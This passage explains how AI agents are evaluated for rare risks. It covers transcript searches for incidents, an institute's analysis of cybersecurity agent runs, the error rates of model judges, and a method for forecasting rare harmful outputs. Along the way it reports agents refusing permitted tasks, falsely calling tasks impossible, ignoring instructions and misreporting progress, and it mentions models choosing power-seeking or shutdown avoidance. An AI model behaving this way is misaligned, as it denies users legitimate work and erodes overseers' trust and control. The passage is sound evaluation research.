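The first review also missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second, much larger search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

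This is reassuring about the kind of incident Anthropic was looking for, but finding all four known cases is weak evidence about how many unknown ones the search would miss. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a search that misses about half. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so the search may be worse at recognising incidents that look different.

A search for rare events can also produce many false alarms. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless transcripts, people would have had to check about 9,200 false alarms to find four real incidents.

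### What average pass rates left out

Reading transcripts can also correct wrong conclusions about an agent's abilities. The AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts of agents built on nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity exercises, or ten attempts per model at each exercise. The exercises ranged from trivial to expert. The institute measured the length and make-up of the transcripts, sorted the agents' comments by type, and looked for reasons for failure other than a lack of skill.

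One agent refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30% of its attempts. Several agents gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said in some form that the task was impossible with the information provided. The institute had told the agents to call a tool at every turn, but two of them did so in less than half of their turns.

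An average pass rate counts refusals as failures. Suppose one agent refuses 30% of the time and succeeds at half of its other attempts, while a second agent never refuses and succeeds 40% of the time. The first agent's 35% pass rate makes it look like the weaker hacker, but it might be the more dangerous of the two if someone found a way to stop it refusing.

Pass rates can hide safety problems in the same way, since two agents with similar scores may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

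The behaviours the institute found were common enough that testers could have noticed most of them in a few dozen transcripts. Its data could easily have missed rare ones. With 710 attempts per model, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs would have had only a 7% chance of appearing for a given model. Careful reading helps testers notice what happened in their runs, but it doesn't make up for having too few runs.

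### Judges, settings and faulty test machines

Many of the institute's transcripts were as long as a novel, so testers often have language models read them. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how the institute and its counterparts in other countries checked how well this works and how much their other choices of method matter.

In one part of the exercise, led by Singapore, two models worked as agents on tasks that tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. On average, the first judge disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the second in about 28%. For most languages, the judges were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. An agent's reported safety could therefore depend on who or what judged it.

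In the language where each agent did best, about 57% of one agent's results and 35% of the other's were safe. In an earlier exercise, where models only had to hold a conversation, the highest share of safe results was about 99%. The models and topics differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that good behaviour in conversation does not reliably predict how a model will act with tools.

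In the other part, the testers ran two open models on cybersecurity tasks, ten times each, and varied one setting at a time. Earlier exercises had found that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", but here the results were mixed:

| What the testers changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Lower for one model, little change for the other |
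| Token limit doubled from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| A single tool or prompt | No significant effect |

These results don't show that such choices are harmless in general. The exercise tested only two models and a few variations, and it had limited statistical power. One model gave up quickly and the other kept going for longer without achieving much, so a higher token limit might still help a stronger model that makes better use of it.

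The test machines may have caused more problems than the settings. The agents ran into software faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which the success rates alone could not reveal. They could still have solved these tasks in other ways, and a more capable model probably would have, but the faults may have contributed to some of the failures.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone queries

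*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate risks too rare to appear in a test. A query that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one if repeated often enough. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both produced harmless answers can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the method uses these differences to predict what will happen with many more queries.

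It has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert each probability into a score, *s* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1 / *n*) = *a* × *s* + *b*, where 1 / *n* is the share of queries with a score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

The unusual score is based on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls in a roughly straight line as the level rises through the extreme values. Engineers use similar methods to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

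The line means that if *p* is written as a power of ten, the size of the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the following hypothetical example, the factor is two thirds.

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (1 in 1,000,000) | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (1 in 464) | forecast |
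| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1 in 60) | forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The forecast suggests that one query among 100,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

The same line can be used to estimate the probability that the behaviour occurs at least once when each query gets one answer:

1 − Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)

The chance that an agent takes a rare action at least once across many queries can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of 10,000 queries independently has a one in 10,000 chance of producing the action, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

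### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance, used a small sample to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger one, and compared the forecast with the actual value. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

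Across all settings, including those with samples of only 100 queries, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. The method can usually tell a risk of one in 100 from one in 100,000, but it occasionally fails badly, perhaps because it depends on only ten queries.

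The new method still did better than a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method was off by a factor of about 250 on average and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%, using samples that contained no such query. Their method's advantage was much larger here. It was typically off by a factor of six or seven, and the bell curve by a factor of 2,000 or more.

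Jones and colleagues also tried the method on unwanted choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different background instructions, for example to act as a medical or sales assistant, and had it choose between two actions in a described situation. Their forecasts of the highest probability of the bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, or by 14 points when no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than the alternative. Choosing between two written options is much simpler than working with real tools, as they acknowledge, so these results may not carry over to an agent's behaviour.

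Applying the method to agents would also be expensive. In most of the experiments, the researchers could calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model's token probabilities. An agent's unwanted actions can take many forms and may come after dozens of steps, so a tester would have to run each task many times. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each would cost $70,000 to $100,000 at the prices Ge and colleagues give for SWE-bench Verified. Even then, if a task had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a harmful action, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none in its 100 runs.

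The most important assumption is that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues studied what happens when the number of queries grows, but not when their content changes. If a test of a web agent contains no police forms, extending a line through its ten worst results won't predict how the agent behaves on one. Attackers also adapt their requests to whatever works, so their queries may soon be very different from those in the test.

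Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries from real users or a small trial release as the test sample. Either would bring the test closer to real use, but a trial release would expose its users, and anyone whose websites the agent visited, to whatever the earlier tests had missed. They also suggest repeating the forecast while a model is in use, so that a developer could see the highest elicitation probabilities rising before the behaviour appeared.
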